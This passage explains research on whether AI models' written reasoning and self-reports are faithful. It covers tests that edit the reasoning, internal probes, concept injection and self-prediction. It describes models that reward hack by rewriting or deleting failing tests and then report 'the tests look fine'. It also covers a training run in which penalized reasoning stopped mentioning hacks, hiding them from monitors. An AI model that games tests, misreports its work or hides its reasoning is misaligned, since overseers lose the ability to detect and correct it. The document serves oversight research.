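A model's failure to mention a hint is more informative if the system responds to it. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) describes a program that wraps around a model and has a second model check whether the explanation credits the hint. If it does not, the program removes the hint and asks again. Any final answer that the hint influences therefore credits it, so the disclosure rate is 100%. The proof assumes that the model always gives the same answer to the same input and that the second model never misjudges an explanation. The second assumption is hard to meet, given how far Young's judges disagreed. Removing one planted hint is also easier than deciding what to remove from a real task. The coding agent's explanation, for example,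 mentions two patches and a line count but leaves out almost everything else that the agent read.

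## Experiments that edit, probe or penalize the written reasoning

In a hint experiment, researchers change what a model reads and then check what it writes. They can also work on the written reasoning directly. They can cut it short or insert a mistake to see whether the answer depends on it. They can take measurements inside the network as it writes to see how much it has already worked out. They can also reward or penalize the text during training to see whether it stays useful to a reader.

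### Cutting and corrupting the text

Suppose the coding agent writes four sentences comparing patches A and B, then chooses B. A researcher deletes the last three sentences and asks the agent to choose straight away. If it still chooses B, the deleted sentences probably didn't affect its choice.

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, ran this test on a model with 175 billion weights, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The model predates those trained to reason at length, and its chains of thought averaged only four sentences. The reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions.

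The researchers also inserted mistakes into the model's working. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the share of the population that owns at least four is 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the working, the model continued from there, got 6% and picked a wrong option. The two tests ranked the eight tasks in almost the same order.

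Experiments did not support two other explanations for the benefit of written reasoning. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots did not raise accuracy, although a longer text gives a model more computation before it answers. Accuracy also stayed about the same when another model reworded the text, which would have removed any useful information hidden in the choice of words.

A model can rely on written reasoning that barely improves its accuracy. On a set of logic exam questions, writing out the reasoning raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet the answers depended on the text more than in any other task except algebra. On seven of the eight tasks, the answers with and without reasoning differed more often for a model with 13 billion weights than for the large model. Lanham and colleagues suspected that the large model could often answer confidently without the text. They tested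 this with addition problems and found that answers depended less on the text when the models were bigger or the sums were easier.

The experiments provided no independent view of how the model reached its answers, so they could not show which texts were faithful. Written reasoning can correctly describe the basis of an answer even if the model settled on that answer first, and it can leave something out even when it drives the answer.

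The same limit applies to some of the evidence in defense of written reasoning. Zaman and Srivastava took explanations that had failed the hint test and replaced each one with three dots. If the model then no longer gave the hinted answer, they counted the explanation as faithful. Such a change shows that the text helped produce the hinted answer, but a reader would still find no mention of the hint in it.

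### Harder tasks make the text matter more

Lanham and colleagues asked for the final answer in a separate message, which gives the model a chance to start again from the question. Jia and Mu (2026) removed that chance in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. They took problems that a model had solved correctly, corrupted one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and made the model continue from there. The model could ignore the error, notice and correct it, or follow it to a wrong answer.

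The tests covered three small open models on school mathematics (GSM8K), the broad MMLU exam and a collection of hard reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard). The table gives the share of runs in which the model followed the error to a wrong answer, with its ordinary accuracy on the task in brackets.

| Task | Gemma 2, 9B | Llama 3.1, 8B | DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 3.9% (86.5%) | 12.4% (55.3%) | 5.1% (38.5%) |
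| MMLU | 22.3% (74.8%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 2.7% (52.4%) |
| Hard reasoning | 40.9% (57.9%) | 65.5% (40.1%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

Gemma and Llama followed errors more often on tasks where they were less accurate. The DeepSeek model, which learned from a model trained to reason at length, followed far fewer errors, and how often it did so did not vary consistently with its accuracy. Current commercial models are also trained to reason at length, so the figures for Gemma and Llama may overstate how easily an error would mislead a commercial model.

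The table's rows are not directly comparable, because the researchers inserted wrong numbers in the school mathematics and wrong statements in the other tasks. They therefore ran the missing combinations on Gemma. Wrong numbers misled it in 3.9% of runs on school mathematics and 64.5% on a hard arithmetic task. Wrong statements misled it in 6.5% and 18.6%, respectively. Adding one to a number had about as much effect as more than doubling it. Within MMLU, where every question has the same format, the share of misled runs ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts.

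Human readers checked a sample of the runs and thought the automatic labels had overcounted followed errors on the hard reasoning tasks. In the randomly drawn part of the sample, they put the share of followed errors on those tasks at 24%, compared with 44% under the automatic labels. They found 15% on MMLU and none on school mathematics, so the order of the tasks by this share did not change. The labels are much less reliable for separating ignored errors from corrected ones. Among runs without a followed error, the share that the judging model labeled "ignored" ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on the instructions Jia and Mu gave it.

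The results also show that if a harness changed one number in unsealed reasoning, a model like Gemma working on hard arithmetic would reach a wrong answer about two times in three. A seal would prevent that edit, but it would not prevent a wrong number in a tool's output, which Jia and Mu point out is another case their test resembles.

Choosing between two short patches is probably easy for a current model, so the coding agent would quite likely have chosen B even if someone had corrupted its written comparison. That would not make the original comparison false. Jia and Mu measured only whether the text affects the answer, and they note that a model could ignore its text and still have described its computation correctly.

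### When the network already holds the answer

To learn what a model has worked out before it writes its conclusion, researchers have to look inside the network. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, did this with two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. At many points in each chain of thought, they tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways:

- A probe, a small program trained for this purpose, read the network's internal numbers for the text so far.
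- The researchers cut the reasoning off and made the model answer at once.
- Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and named an answer if the text had indicated one.

On MMLU questions, which mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the beginning, while the reader of the text could not name the answer until much later. On GPQA-Diamond, a harder subset of the GPQA science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved at similar rates.

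On an MMLU question about what people meant by the term "New World Order", the probe gave more than 90% probability to DeepSeek-R1's eventual answer before the model had written anything. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's estimate stayed the same. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning. In 215 of 522 MMLU responses from DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence was at least 90% throughout.

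A probe shows only that the answer can be worked out from the network's internal numbers, and the network might not be using that information. The forced answers are stronger evidence because the model itself gives them. Gemini, the text reader, could decline to answer if the text had not pointed to an option, and the researchers did not want it to solve the question itself. The gap therefore shows that the text had not yet revealed the model's likely answer, but not that any of the text was false.

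Further reasoning can also help when the answer looks settled. On a question about Python, the probe reached 90% confidence in an answer that fits Python 2. At step 38, DeepSeek-R1 considered how Python 3 behaves, and both the text and the probe switched to a different answer. Stopping the model as soon as the probe was 95% confident saved 68% of the text on MMLU and kept 97% of the model's accuracy. Most of the omitted text was unnecessary, but the lost accuracy suggests that some of it would have corrected mistakes.

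A response with many second thoughts is some evidence that the model was unsure. Gemini marked the places where DeepSeek-R1 backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realization. There were about 2 of these per 100 steps in the consistently confident MMLU responses and 4.5 in the others. It is much harder to match a single "wait" to a change inside the network. On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1's reconsiderations tended to follow shifts in the probe's estimate, but GPT-OSS's seemed to come before them, and the pattern changed with the number of steps the researchers looked at.

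### Which sentences matter

Readers of a long chain of thought usually want to know which steps decided the result. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* measures this by letting the model continue many times from the same point and counting how often it reaches the same final answer:

`importance of a step = P(same answer | text including the step) − P(same answer | text before the step)`

The paper gives an example in which the model, working on a geometry problem, writes that it may have made an error in the setup and should check again. In a later step, it writes that the error may be in the coordinates of point A. The two steps look equally important, but the first did not change the probability, while the second, which uncovered a sign error, raised it from about 52% to 94%.

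Steps like the second are rare. The researchers generated 1,800 solutions to mathematics problems with each of several small Qwen3 models and sampled 50 continuations at every step. In the test set for the smallest model, with its extended reasoning mode off, only 1.8% of steps clearly shifted the probability by more than 10 percentage points. The researchers then asked other language models to find those steps by reading the text. The best model scored about a ninth of the maximum possible given the measurement noise.

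Readers trained for the task did better, especially on solutions that ended in a wrong answer. In those solutions, 55–60% of the steps they ranked in the top 0.5% were important, compared with 8–16% in correct solutions. The researchers suggest that a mistake may be easier to spot than the step that made a solution work, and that many wrong solutions go wrong at the final answer, which is an easy place to guess. All the readers were language models, so people might do better or worse.

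A step can score zero and still be needed. For example, a capable model evaluating a logical expression might work out the same subexpression in every continuation. Writing it down would then not change the probability of the final answer, but deleting or corrupting it might.

The researchers also measured importance in a hint experiment with 100 stories in which readers had strongly agreed that the story's author behaved badly. When a hint suggested that the author was not in the wrong, the smallest Qwen3 model took that view 95% of the time, up from 37%. The share of responses with at least one important step fell from 58% without the hint to 15% with it. In the other 85% of responses with the hint, the model's answer was practically fixed before it began to reason, so even a sentence that mentioned the hint would have made no difference. A hint test would still have given the model credit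 for mentioning it.

### Dependence and disclosure

An editing test and a hint test can therefore give conflicting results for the same text. The table shows four ways the stray comment recommending patch B might lead the coding agent to choose that patch.

| | The reasoning reports the comment's influence | The reasoning leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| The choice depends on the text | The agent writes that it will follow the comment unless B turns out to be longer, then counts the lines in writing | Because of the comment, the agent lists only B's advantages, and the written list settles the choice |
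| The choice does not depend on the text | The agent has already settled on B because of the comment, and writes this down | The agent has already settled on B because of the comment, and writes a comparison of line counts |

An editing test can show whether the agent's choice depends on the text, and a hint test can show whether the text reports the comment. The agent passes the editing test if its choice depends on a text that lists only B's advantages, even though that text is incomplete. It fails if it had already settled on B and then accurately wrote down why, because editing the text would not change the choice. The second text is much more useful to the customer, who wants to know why the agent chose B.

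Outsiders can run these tests on open models, but mostly not on the big commercial services. The customer never receives the network's internal numbers, and the seals that stop a harness from tampering with the reasoning also stop a researcher from editing it. The provider would have to run the tests, and a customer would have to trust the results or ask for some proof of them.

### Text that helps predict behavior

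A supervisor who wants to catch an agent cheating does not need to know how the network produced every word. It is enough if reading the reasoning makes the supervisor better at predicting or detecting what the agent does. This property, informativeness, is easier to measure than faithfulness. One observer sees only the agent's actions and outputs, another also sees the reasoning, and the researcher compares their results:

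`informativeness = success rate with the reasoning − success rate without it`

In OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues looked for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score from an automatic grader without doing the task as intended, for example by rewriting a failing test. They had a second model read o3-mini's chain of thought on coding tasks and found that this can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. The monitor could be a weaker model, GPT-4o, which is encouraging for a company that has to supervise an agent more capable than its monitoring tools.

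Boppana and colleagues also cite *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), in which Mayne and colleagues found that models' explanations of themselves help predict their behavior. But the gain varies with what the observer is looking for, and it was small at best when Gema and colleagues had a model look for tailored answers.

A false statement can still be informative. Suppose an agent writes "the tests look fine now" nearly every time it has deleted a test and hardly ever otherwise. A supervisor who had noticed the pattern could use the sentence to find the deletions. A faithful explanation may also do little to help predict what an agent will do. The agent may be giving its true reason when it writes "I chose B because it was the simplest", but the customer still wouldn't know what it would do when the simplest patch is also the riskiest.

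Informativeness is measured by comparing success rates, so it does not show whether any particular explanation is right. This is a modest drawback for a supervisor who reads thousands of transcripts and investigates the suspicious ones, because the text is useful if it helps catch more cheats, even if many explanations are incomplete. It is a serious drawback for a court or a customer trying to establish why an agent made one particular decision.

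### A penalty on the written reasoning

A developer who discovers reward hacking by reading a model's reasoning might try to penalize the model whenever its reasoning mentions a hack. But the model can avoid the penalty by hacking less or by mentioning it less. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google saw the effect of penalizing written reasoning by accident, when a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts was also applied to a model's reasoning.

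Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the figures in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). They come from a small training run that was not part of any production model.

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words associated with hacking in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Signs of hacking in the solutions | Rose by 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

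The solutions showed more signs of hacking over time, although anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. If the number of hacks rose in proportion to those signs, there were 1,260 hacks at the end for every 1,000 at the beginning. Hacks that the reasoning didn't mention would have risen from 112 to about 459, roughly four times as many, while those it mentioned would have fallen only from 888 to about 801. Hacking-related words in the reasoning therefore declined much faster than the disclosure of hacks, perhaps because the model used fewer or milder words when it did mention them.

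In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's conclusion that the penalty caused the decline. But the comparison involves only one small run of each kind, so the size of the effect could be quite different in a large production model. Nearly two thirds of the hacks were still visible in the reasoning at the end of the penalized run, so the penalty made the text less informative but not useless.

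Baker and colleagues found that light training pressure on the written reasoning, with a monitor's verdict included in the reward, produced more capable and better-behaved agents, though they also warn in their paper's full title of "the risks of promoting obfuscation". In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) instead propose training models so that their descriptions of themselves, including their chains of thought, match their behavior. A penalty on words like "hack" ignores whether the two match, so a model that honestly admits to a hack gets a lower reward than one that hacks without mentioning it.

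Google now cites the accident as an example of why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning. Its safety researchers are also planning in case the text stops being informative for some other reason. Google DeepMind's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026) describes heavy investment in reading models' reasoning, but says that if this stopped working, the team would probably rely next on AI control, meaning monitoring and restrictions designed to work even if a model tries to get around them.

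### What a perfect log of the reasoning preserves

If the model in Google's run had signed every chain of thought and an outside party had kept a complete copy, the log from the end of training would pass every check that the log from the beginning passed. But a reader would have to interpret a transcript that doesn't mention a hack differently depending on which log it came from.

By the formula for silence from the hint experiments, if 20% of solutions were hacks at both the beginning and the end of training, about 2.7% of transcripts that mention no hack would conceal one at the beginning and about 8.3% would at the end. Signing happens after the model has written the text, so the log preserves the model's omissions and anything it wrote after it had already settled on an answer.

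A hardware-signed hash of the weights could show which of these two versions wrote a transcript, but not whether training had penalized the reasoning. That would require evidence about the training run. PAL\*M, the property-attestation prototype, already covers some training operations. A similar system that also recorded the grader's inputs could let a developer show that they never included the reasoning. In Google's case, such a record might have alerted the developers to the accident.

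## Whether models can report their own internal states

Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, correctly answers that 36 + 59 is 95. When asked how it got the answer, it describes the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that researchers traced the sum through the network and found two parallel paths. One roughly estimated the total, in the low 90s, and the other computed the exact last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. The model's explanation correctly includes 6 + 9, but the tens digit came from the rough estimate, not from carrying a 1.

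The mismatch probably comes from training. The model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, but it had to learn to calculate them internally without such examples, and it developed its own method.

The check depends on the researchers' reconstruction of the computation. Anthropic acknowledges that its method captured only a fraction of what the network did and that analyzing a prompt of a few dozen words took hours of human effort. The coding agent's remark about patch B follows thousands of words of code and test output, so checking it this way would have been impractical.

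### Concept injection

Researchers can avoid the reconstruction by creating the internal state themselves and then asking the model about it. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word fragment. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, first released in 2025, altered these numbers as follows:

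1. Record the activations as the model is about to answer "Tell me about bread."
2. Subtract the average activations for the same request with other words. The difference, v, represents the concept of bread.
3. Tell the model that a researcher can inject thoughts into its network.
4. On some trials, add v to the activations at one layer while the model reads the question and replies. On the others, add nothing.
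5. Ask whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about.

If h is the original list of activations, the altered list is

`h′ = h + α·v`

where α sets the strength of the injection. The prompt is the same in both kinds of trial, so the model can't work out from it which kind it is in. The researcher knows what the right answer is, at least if v really does represent bread.

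Lindsey tried this with 50 randomly chosen words. A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, named the concept correctly, and reported an injection before mentioning the concept. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time, and Opus 4 did about as well. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the production models reported one. Injecting the same concepts before unrelated questions whose answer was "no" did not produce more "yes" answers, so the injections were not simply making the model agreeable.

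These rates make a "yes" much more informative than a "no". Suppose half of the trials contain an injection, and the model reports 20% of those and never reports one otherwise. A "yes" then proves there was an injection, but a "no" lowers the probability of one only from 50% to 44%. In one failed trial, where the injected concept was "ocean", the model denied any injected thought and then added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

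The successful replies also contained many details that nobody can check. When the concept was "algorithms", the model compared the experience to someone turning on a light in a dark room full of tools. The experiment supports the model's claim that it detected a concept and its name for that concept, but the model may have made up the rest.

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into Opus 4.1's reply. When asked about it, the model said the word was an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the activations from before the reply, the model accepted the word as its own. Its answer therefore depended partly on its earlier internal state, not only on how odd the word looked. A coding agent might likewise disown a sentence that a dishonest harness had inserted into its reply, although "all 212 tests passed" would be much harder to recognize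 as foreign than "bread". Anyone who can alter the activations could also make the agent accept an inserted sentence as its own.

### Results from open models

Outsiders can't repeat the experiment on Claude because they have no access to its activations. Opus 4.1, the newest model Lindsey tested, is several generations behind Anthropic's current models. Later studies use open models. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two of the largest. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studied a smaller one, Gemma 3, in detail.

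| Study | Model | Reported an injection | Also named the concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1 | At least 20% | About 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B | Up to 54% | Up to 14% | 0 of 30 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Llama 3.1 405B | Up to 32% | Up to 13% | 0 of 50 |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | Gemma 3 27B | 11% | 5% | 0% |

The rates for Qwen and Llama come from the best layers and exclude garbled replies, so the table is not a fair ranking of the models. It shows that noticing an injection is easier than naming the concept. When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is. A correct name may come from the injection itself, which pushes the model toward talking about the concept. When the researchers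 stopped injecting before Qwen began its reply, Qwen named the concept correctly much less often.

In the control questions, an injected model answered at many layers that a different model had received an injection about as often as it answered that it had received one itself. Even at one of its better settings, Qwen answered "yes" 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported its own injections more often than that at those settings, so the effect is probably real, but a sizable share of the "yes" answers may have nothing to do with introspection.

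### What the layers contain and what the model says

A model may deny that a concept was injected into its activations even though they contain clear signs of the injection. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B during the first part of a conversation, using text fixed in advance, and stopped the injection before asking the model about it. Any sign of the injection therefore had to come from what the network had stored about the earlier text. The researchers measured the probability of "yes" instead of waiting for the model to choose a word.

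When the model was simply asked, the injection raised its probability of answering "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. Converting the activations at each layer into word probabilities, as if that layer were the last, showed that under some prompts the probability of "yes" approached 100% a few layers before the end and then dropped sharply. Someone who read only the output would have underestimated how strongly the network had detected the injection.

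The results depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. After the model read a document explaining how a network might access its own earlier states, the probability of "yes" was 39.9% with an injection and 0.8% without. Across 24 prompts, accuracy ranged from 50% (chance) to 84%. The most accurate prompt was meaningless filler text followed by a vague question about whether some concept seemed especially salient. The explanatory document helped the first model but lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B from 75% to 38%.

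Some of this sensitivity may not be specific to introspection. Injections also changed the model's answers to confusing factual questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, and under several prompts these answers changed more than its answers about injections. Results were similar whether the model was told the truth or falsely told that researchers had retrained it on a concept, so it apparently could not identify the kind of change they had made.

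*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* offers an explanation for the denials. In Gemma 3, some internal components promote "no" by default, and an injection has to suppress them before the model will say "yes". When the researchers removed the activation direction associated with refusing requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. They suspect that the training that teaches models to refuse requests also teaches them to deny having thoughts or internal states. If so, when a model tells a customer that it has nothing to report about its internal state, the answer may reflect that training more than the state.

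Training also seems to produce the low rate of false alarms. Before it was trained to act as an assistant, Gemma 3 reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. In OLMo, another open model, false alarms fell to about zero only after training on pairs of better and worse answers.

### Introspection or anomaly detection?

Lindsey sets four conditions for introspective awareness. The report must be accurate. It must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have produced a different report. The state must not affect the report only through text the model has already written. The model must also represent something about the state, such as "this is a thought about love", before putting it into words. A model pushed toward the word "love" might write "I am thinking about" and then "love" without having represented anything about itself. Lindsey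 acknowledges having only indirect evidence that models meet this last condition.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) make a similar condition central to their critique in *Can LLMs Introspect?*. They point out that a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations became unusually large. The rule would detect injections reliably without representing anything about its own states, so a good detection rate is not enough to show introspection in their sense.

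Singh and colleagues also tested whether models can tell an injection from other anomalies. In a third kind of trial, they did not alter the model's activations, but the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. When the only options were "injection" and "nothing", Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often called these trials injections. When they added the option of a manipulated prompt, Llama still favored "injection" and did little better than chance, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may be responding to anything unusual. They add that a model that fails to identify the source of a state may still be able to introspect, since a system might represent a thought correctly without knowing where it came from.

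A model may also notice a disturbance easily because the disturbance is easy to find in its activations. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, injected a vector into one of nine numbered sentences and asked OLMo 3 32B which one they had altered. They also trained a probe to find the sentence from the model's activations. In an untrained network with random weights, the probe was right 37% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Early in training, the probe was right 98% of the time, while the model's answers were still no better than guesses. By the end of pretraining, the probe reached 99% and the model 90%.

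The model's result fell from 90% to 38% when the researchers injected the vector at a different layer. A model that can report such a conspicuous trace also may not be able to report ordinary computations, which can leave traces as faint as the one Belay's probe found in a small arithmetic network.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* that anomaly detection can be a form of introspection. They count detecting an internal change as introspective access if the report depends on the change, the route is internal, and the report is not a direct translation of the change into words. They asked three open models which of ten positions in a text, if any, had received an injection. The models found the right position 44% to 66% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing. The researchers kept only the 300 concepts that each model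 had located best in earlier tests, so these figures are for favorable cases. Llama 3.1 8B also wrongly named a position in 37% of the trials without an injection.

More importantly, Zou and colleagues found one group of components that influences whether the model reports an injection at all, and another that helps select which position it reports. When they made the second group attend to a different position, the models most often reported that one instead. This is direct evidence of how models produce a self-report, which behavior alone cannot provide. It shows how a model locates an injection, but does not show that the model has any general view of its own processing.

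Lederman and Mahowald are less troubled by the models' failure to identify what they have detected. They compare it to an influential account of human introspection by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, in which people often notice that something has happened in their minds and then make up an explanation. The comparison may be fair, but it doesn't help a customer who needs the explanation to be correct.

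For the coding agent, the kinds of states a model can report matter more than which definition is correct. The stray comment recommending patch B reaches the agent as ordinary text and influences it as other text does. There may be no anomaly for the agent to notice, so even a perfect score on injection tests would give little reason to believe its explanation that it chose a patch "because it was the simplest".

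### Does a model know itself better than an observer does?

A model has privileged access to a fact about itself if it can report that fact when an observer with the same visible evidence cannot. Concept injection hides the fact from the observer because the prompt contains no sign of it. For naturally occurring states, researchers must compare the model's report with an observer's guess.

A dispute over temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks each word, shows why a model's self-reports need to be compared with another model's inferences from the same text. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki et al., 2026), Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan reported that a model could identify its own temperature after writing a sentence. Other researchers then asked for a "crazy" sentence and a "factual" one. The model generally reported a high temperature after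 the first and a low one after the second, whatever the real setting was. A different model that read the same text could infer the temperature just as well.

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) reports a positive result from having models predict their own behavior. A typical question described a prompt and asked what the second character of the model's reply would be, or whether the reply would favor the short-term option. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The researchers then ran the model on the prompt to find the right answer, so the ground truth is very reliable.

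Models did badly at predicting their own behavior until researchers trained them on examples of it. Llama 3.1 70B, trained this way, predicted its own behavior with an accuracy 17 percentage points higher than GPT-4o trained on the same examples, although GPT-4o was the more capable model. When the researchers changed a model's behavior by further training, without telling it about the change, its predictions followed the new behavior.

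*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that differences in training may give one model an advantage over another even without introspection. Its tests compare models' statements about language with the probabilities they assign to words and sentences. As Lederman and Mahowald note, it found that some smaller models could not introspect about their linguistic knowledge. The two results may be compatible, since Binder and colleagues trained their models for the task, while the language study looked for an ability that arises without such training.

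A model may also predict its reply simply by starting to compute it, as Binder and colleagues themselves suggest. Singh and colleagues accept that this would be privileged access, but not that it would involve representing an internal state.

Self-prediction could be useful either way. The customer could ask the coding agent, "Would you still have chosen patch B if the comment had not been there?" The provider could check the answer by rerunning the agent without the comment. A model with a good record on such questions could then answer them when reruns are too expensive. No model has such a record yet for work like this. The models Binder and colleagues tested failed on tasks that require reasoning about a long output, such as a story, and GPT-4o's average accuracy was only 49% even after training.

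Stated confidence needs the same comparison, since a model may be confident only because it recognizes that a task is easy. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) investigated this using probes instead of verbal reports. They trained one probe to predict from a model's activations whether its answer to a question would be correct, and others to predict whether that same answer would be correct from different models' activations.

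Overall, a model's own activations gave no clear advantage. But the two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions, so one model's likely success was a good guide to the other's. Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked at the questions on which the models differed. On these, a model's own activations gave an advantage of about 5% for factual questions and none for mathematics. They think the factual advantage comes from whether the model retrieves a particular fact from memory. The result shows that the network contains a little private information about its own correctness, but not that the model can put that information into words.

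Two groups have challenged a further claim, by Li Ji-An and colleagues, that models can monitor and control their own activations. In the monitoring task, models learned from examples to predict labels that the researchers had derived from those activations. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier that saw only the input did as well as the models. When they changed the labels so that they could no longer be predicted from the meaning of the text, the model's accuracy fell to about that of always choosing the most common label.

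Aoki and colleagues tested whether four open models could control their internal states. Each model repeated the same sentence for 50 rounds. After each round, it received a score computed from its activations, for example from how positive the sentence appeared internally, and had to try to raise that score. The model didn't know what the score measured and couldn't change the sentence, so it could succeed only by changing its internal state. In one set of tests, the internal measure of positivity rose over the rounds whether the score rewarded positivity, rewarded negativity or was random. Some differences between these conditions were statistically significant, but they were small and varied across models and datasets.

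### Training models to report on themselves

Developers may be able to train models to introspect better. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, researchers trained a single vector to add to Gemma 3's activations. On concepts not used in training, it raised detection by 75 percentage points and correct naming by 55, without adding false alarms. The researchers take this as evidence that the model already had an ability it wasn't showing. Singh and colleagues warn that such training may instead teach a model a new technique for one task.

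*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (Tang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows how training can produce reports that are accurate for the wrong reason. The researchers trained small models to report simple internal quantities, such as how active a particular neuron was when the model read a particular word. The software can record that value exactly, so the correct answer is known. For neurons, the report was a number from a small output unit the researchers had added, rather than a sentence.

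Ordinary training gave reports that closely matched the recorded values on new text. The researchers then replaced the neuron's value with another one while the model was running. In an invented example, a neuron usually has a value of 2 at the word "hello", and the model correctly reports 2. If the researchers set the neuron to 7 and the model still reports 2, it has been estimating the value from the text and not reading the neuron. The trained models failed in this way for most neurons in the later layers. Tang and colleagues call it causal bypass, and they use both tests together to diagnose it:

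| Natural values | Replaced values | What the model has learned |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Inaccurate | To infer the value from other clues |
| Inaccurate | Accurate | To notice disturbances, but not to read ordinary values |
| Accurate | Accurate | To read the value itself |

Concept-injection experiments use only replaced values, so by themselves they can't distinguish the second row from the third.

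The researchers fixed most of the problem by replacing values during training as well and rewarding the model for reporting the replacement. The new models also reported natural values more accurately on unfamiliar material, such as text in Bengali. But the skill did not carry over to neurons or layers left out of the training.

Causal bypass would be a serious risk in training a coding agent to explain its choices. The agent might learn which reasons usually go with which kinds of patch, and score well until it made a choice for an unusual reason, such as a stray comment. To test its explanations, researchers therefore need to include cases where they change the real cause but leave the usual clues in place.

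An experiment by Dillon Plunkett and colleagues, which Singh and colleagues describe, comes closer to the agent's kind of claim. The researchers trained models to make decisions by giving randomly chosen weights to features of the options, and the models could then report those weights accurately. The researchers had set the weights themselves, so they could check the reports, and because the weights were random, a model could not have guessed them from what people normally prefer. But the researchers note that the models may have been recalling stored knowledge about their preferences, not observing a decision as they made it. Such a model might correctly say that it generally prefers simple patches and still be wrong about why it chose patch B.

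Belinda Li and colleagues trained models to explain their own computations, including which features their activations encode and which parts of the input cause an output. According to Ashuach and colleagues, these models explained themselves better than other models trained to explain them did, which suggests that models have some advantage in explaining themselves. The correct explanations used in training come from interpretability experiments, so the training can be no more reliable than those experiments.

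In December 2025, OpenAI described training a version of GPT-5 to follow its answer, when asked, with a "confession" of any instructions it had broken. OpenAI rewarded the confession only for honesty, and admitting to a shortcut did not reduce the model's reward for the answer. In tests unlike its training, which covered made-up facts, ignored instructions, scheming and reward hacking, the model often confessed to behavior that its answer had hidden. Training modestly improved its honesty.

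A grader can reward honest confessions only if it can tell what happened. It can check the claim "I deleted two failing tests" against the files. If the agent confesses that it chose patch B because of the comment, the grader needs results from runs without the comment. Otherwise, it may reward whichever explanation sounds most candid.

### Translating activations into text

Some tools bypass the model's own account by having a second model, trained for the purpose, describe the first model's activations in words. An auditor might extract the coding agent's activations from just before it chose patch B and receive the description "following a recommendation found in the file". The second model was not trained to please customers or make the agent look good, but its description is still generated text.

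A model's description of activations may be plausible for the same reason that a model's self-report is. Millicent Li and colleagues, whose work Ashuach and colleagues summarize, argue that such descriptions often draw on what the describing model already knows instead of decoding the activations. These methods could succeed on existing benchmarks without access to the internals of the model they were describing, so a high benchmark score is weak evidence that a tool reads activations correctly.

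Tang and colleagues' test would help here too. The auditor could replace part of the activations and see whether the description changes to match, and could also give the describing model only the agent's text and see whether it produces the same description. A proof of inference could show that the description came from the recorded activations, but not that it was correct. If the tool reports that the agent was following the comment, the most direct check is still to rerun the agent without the comment.
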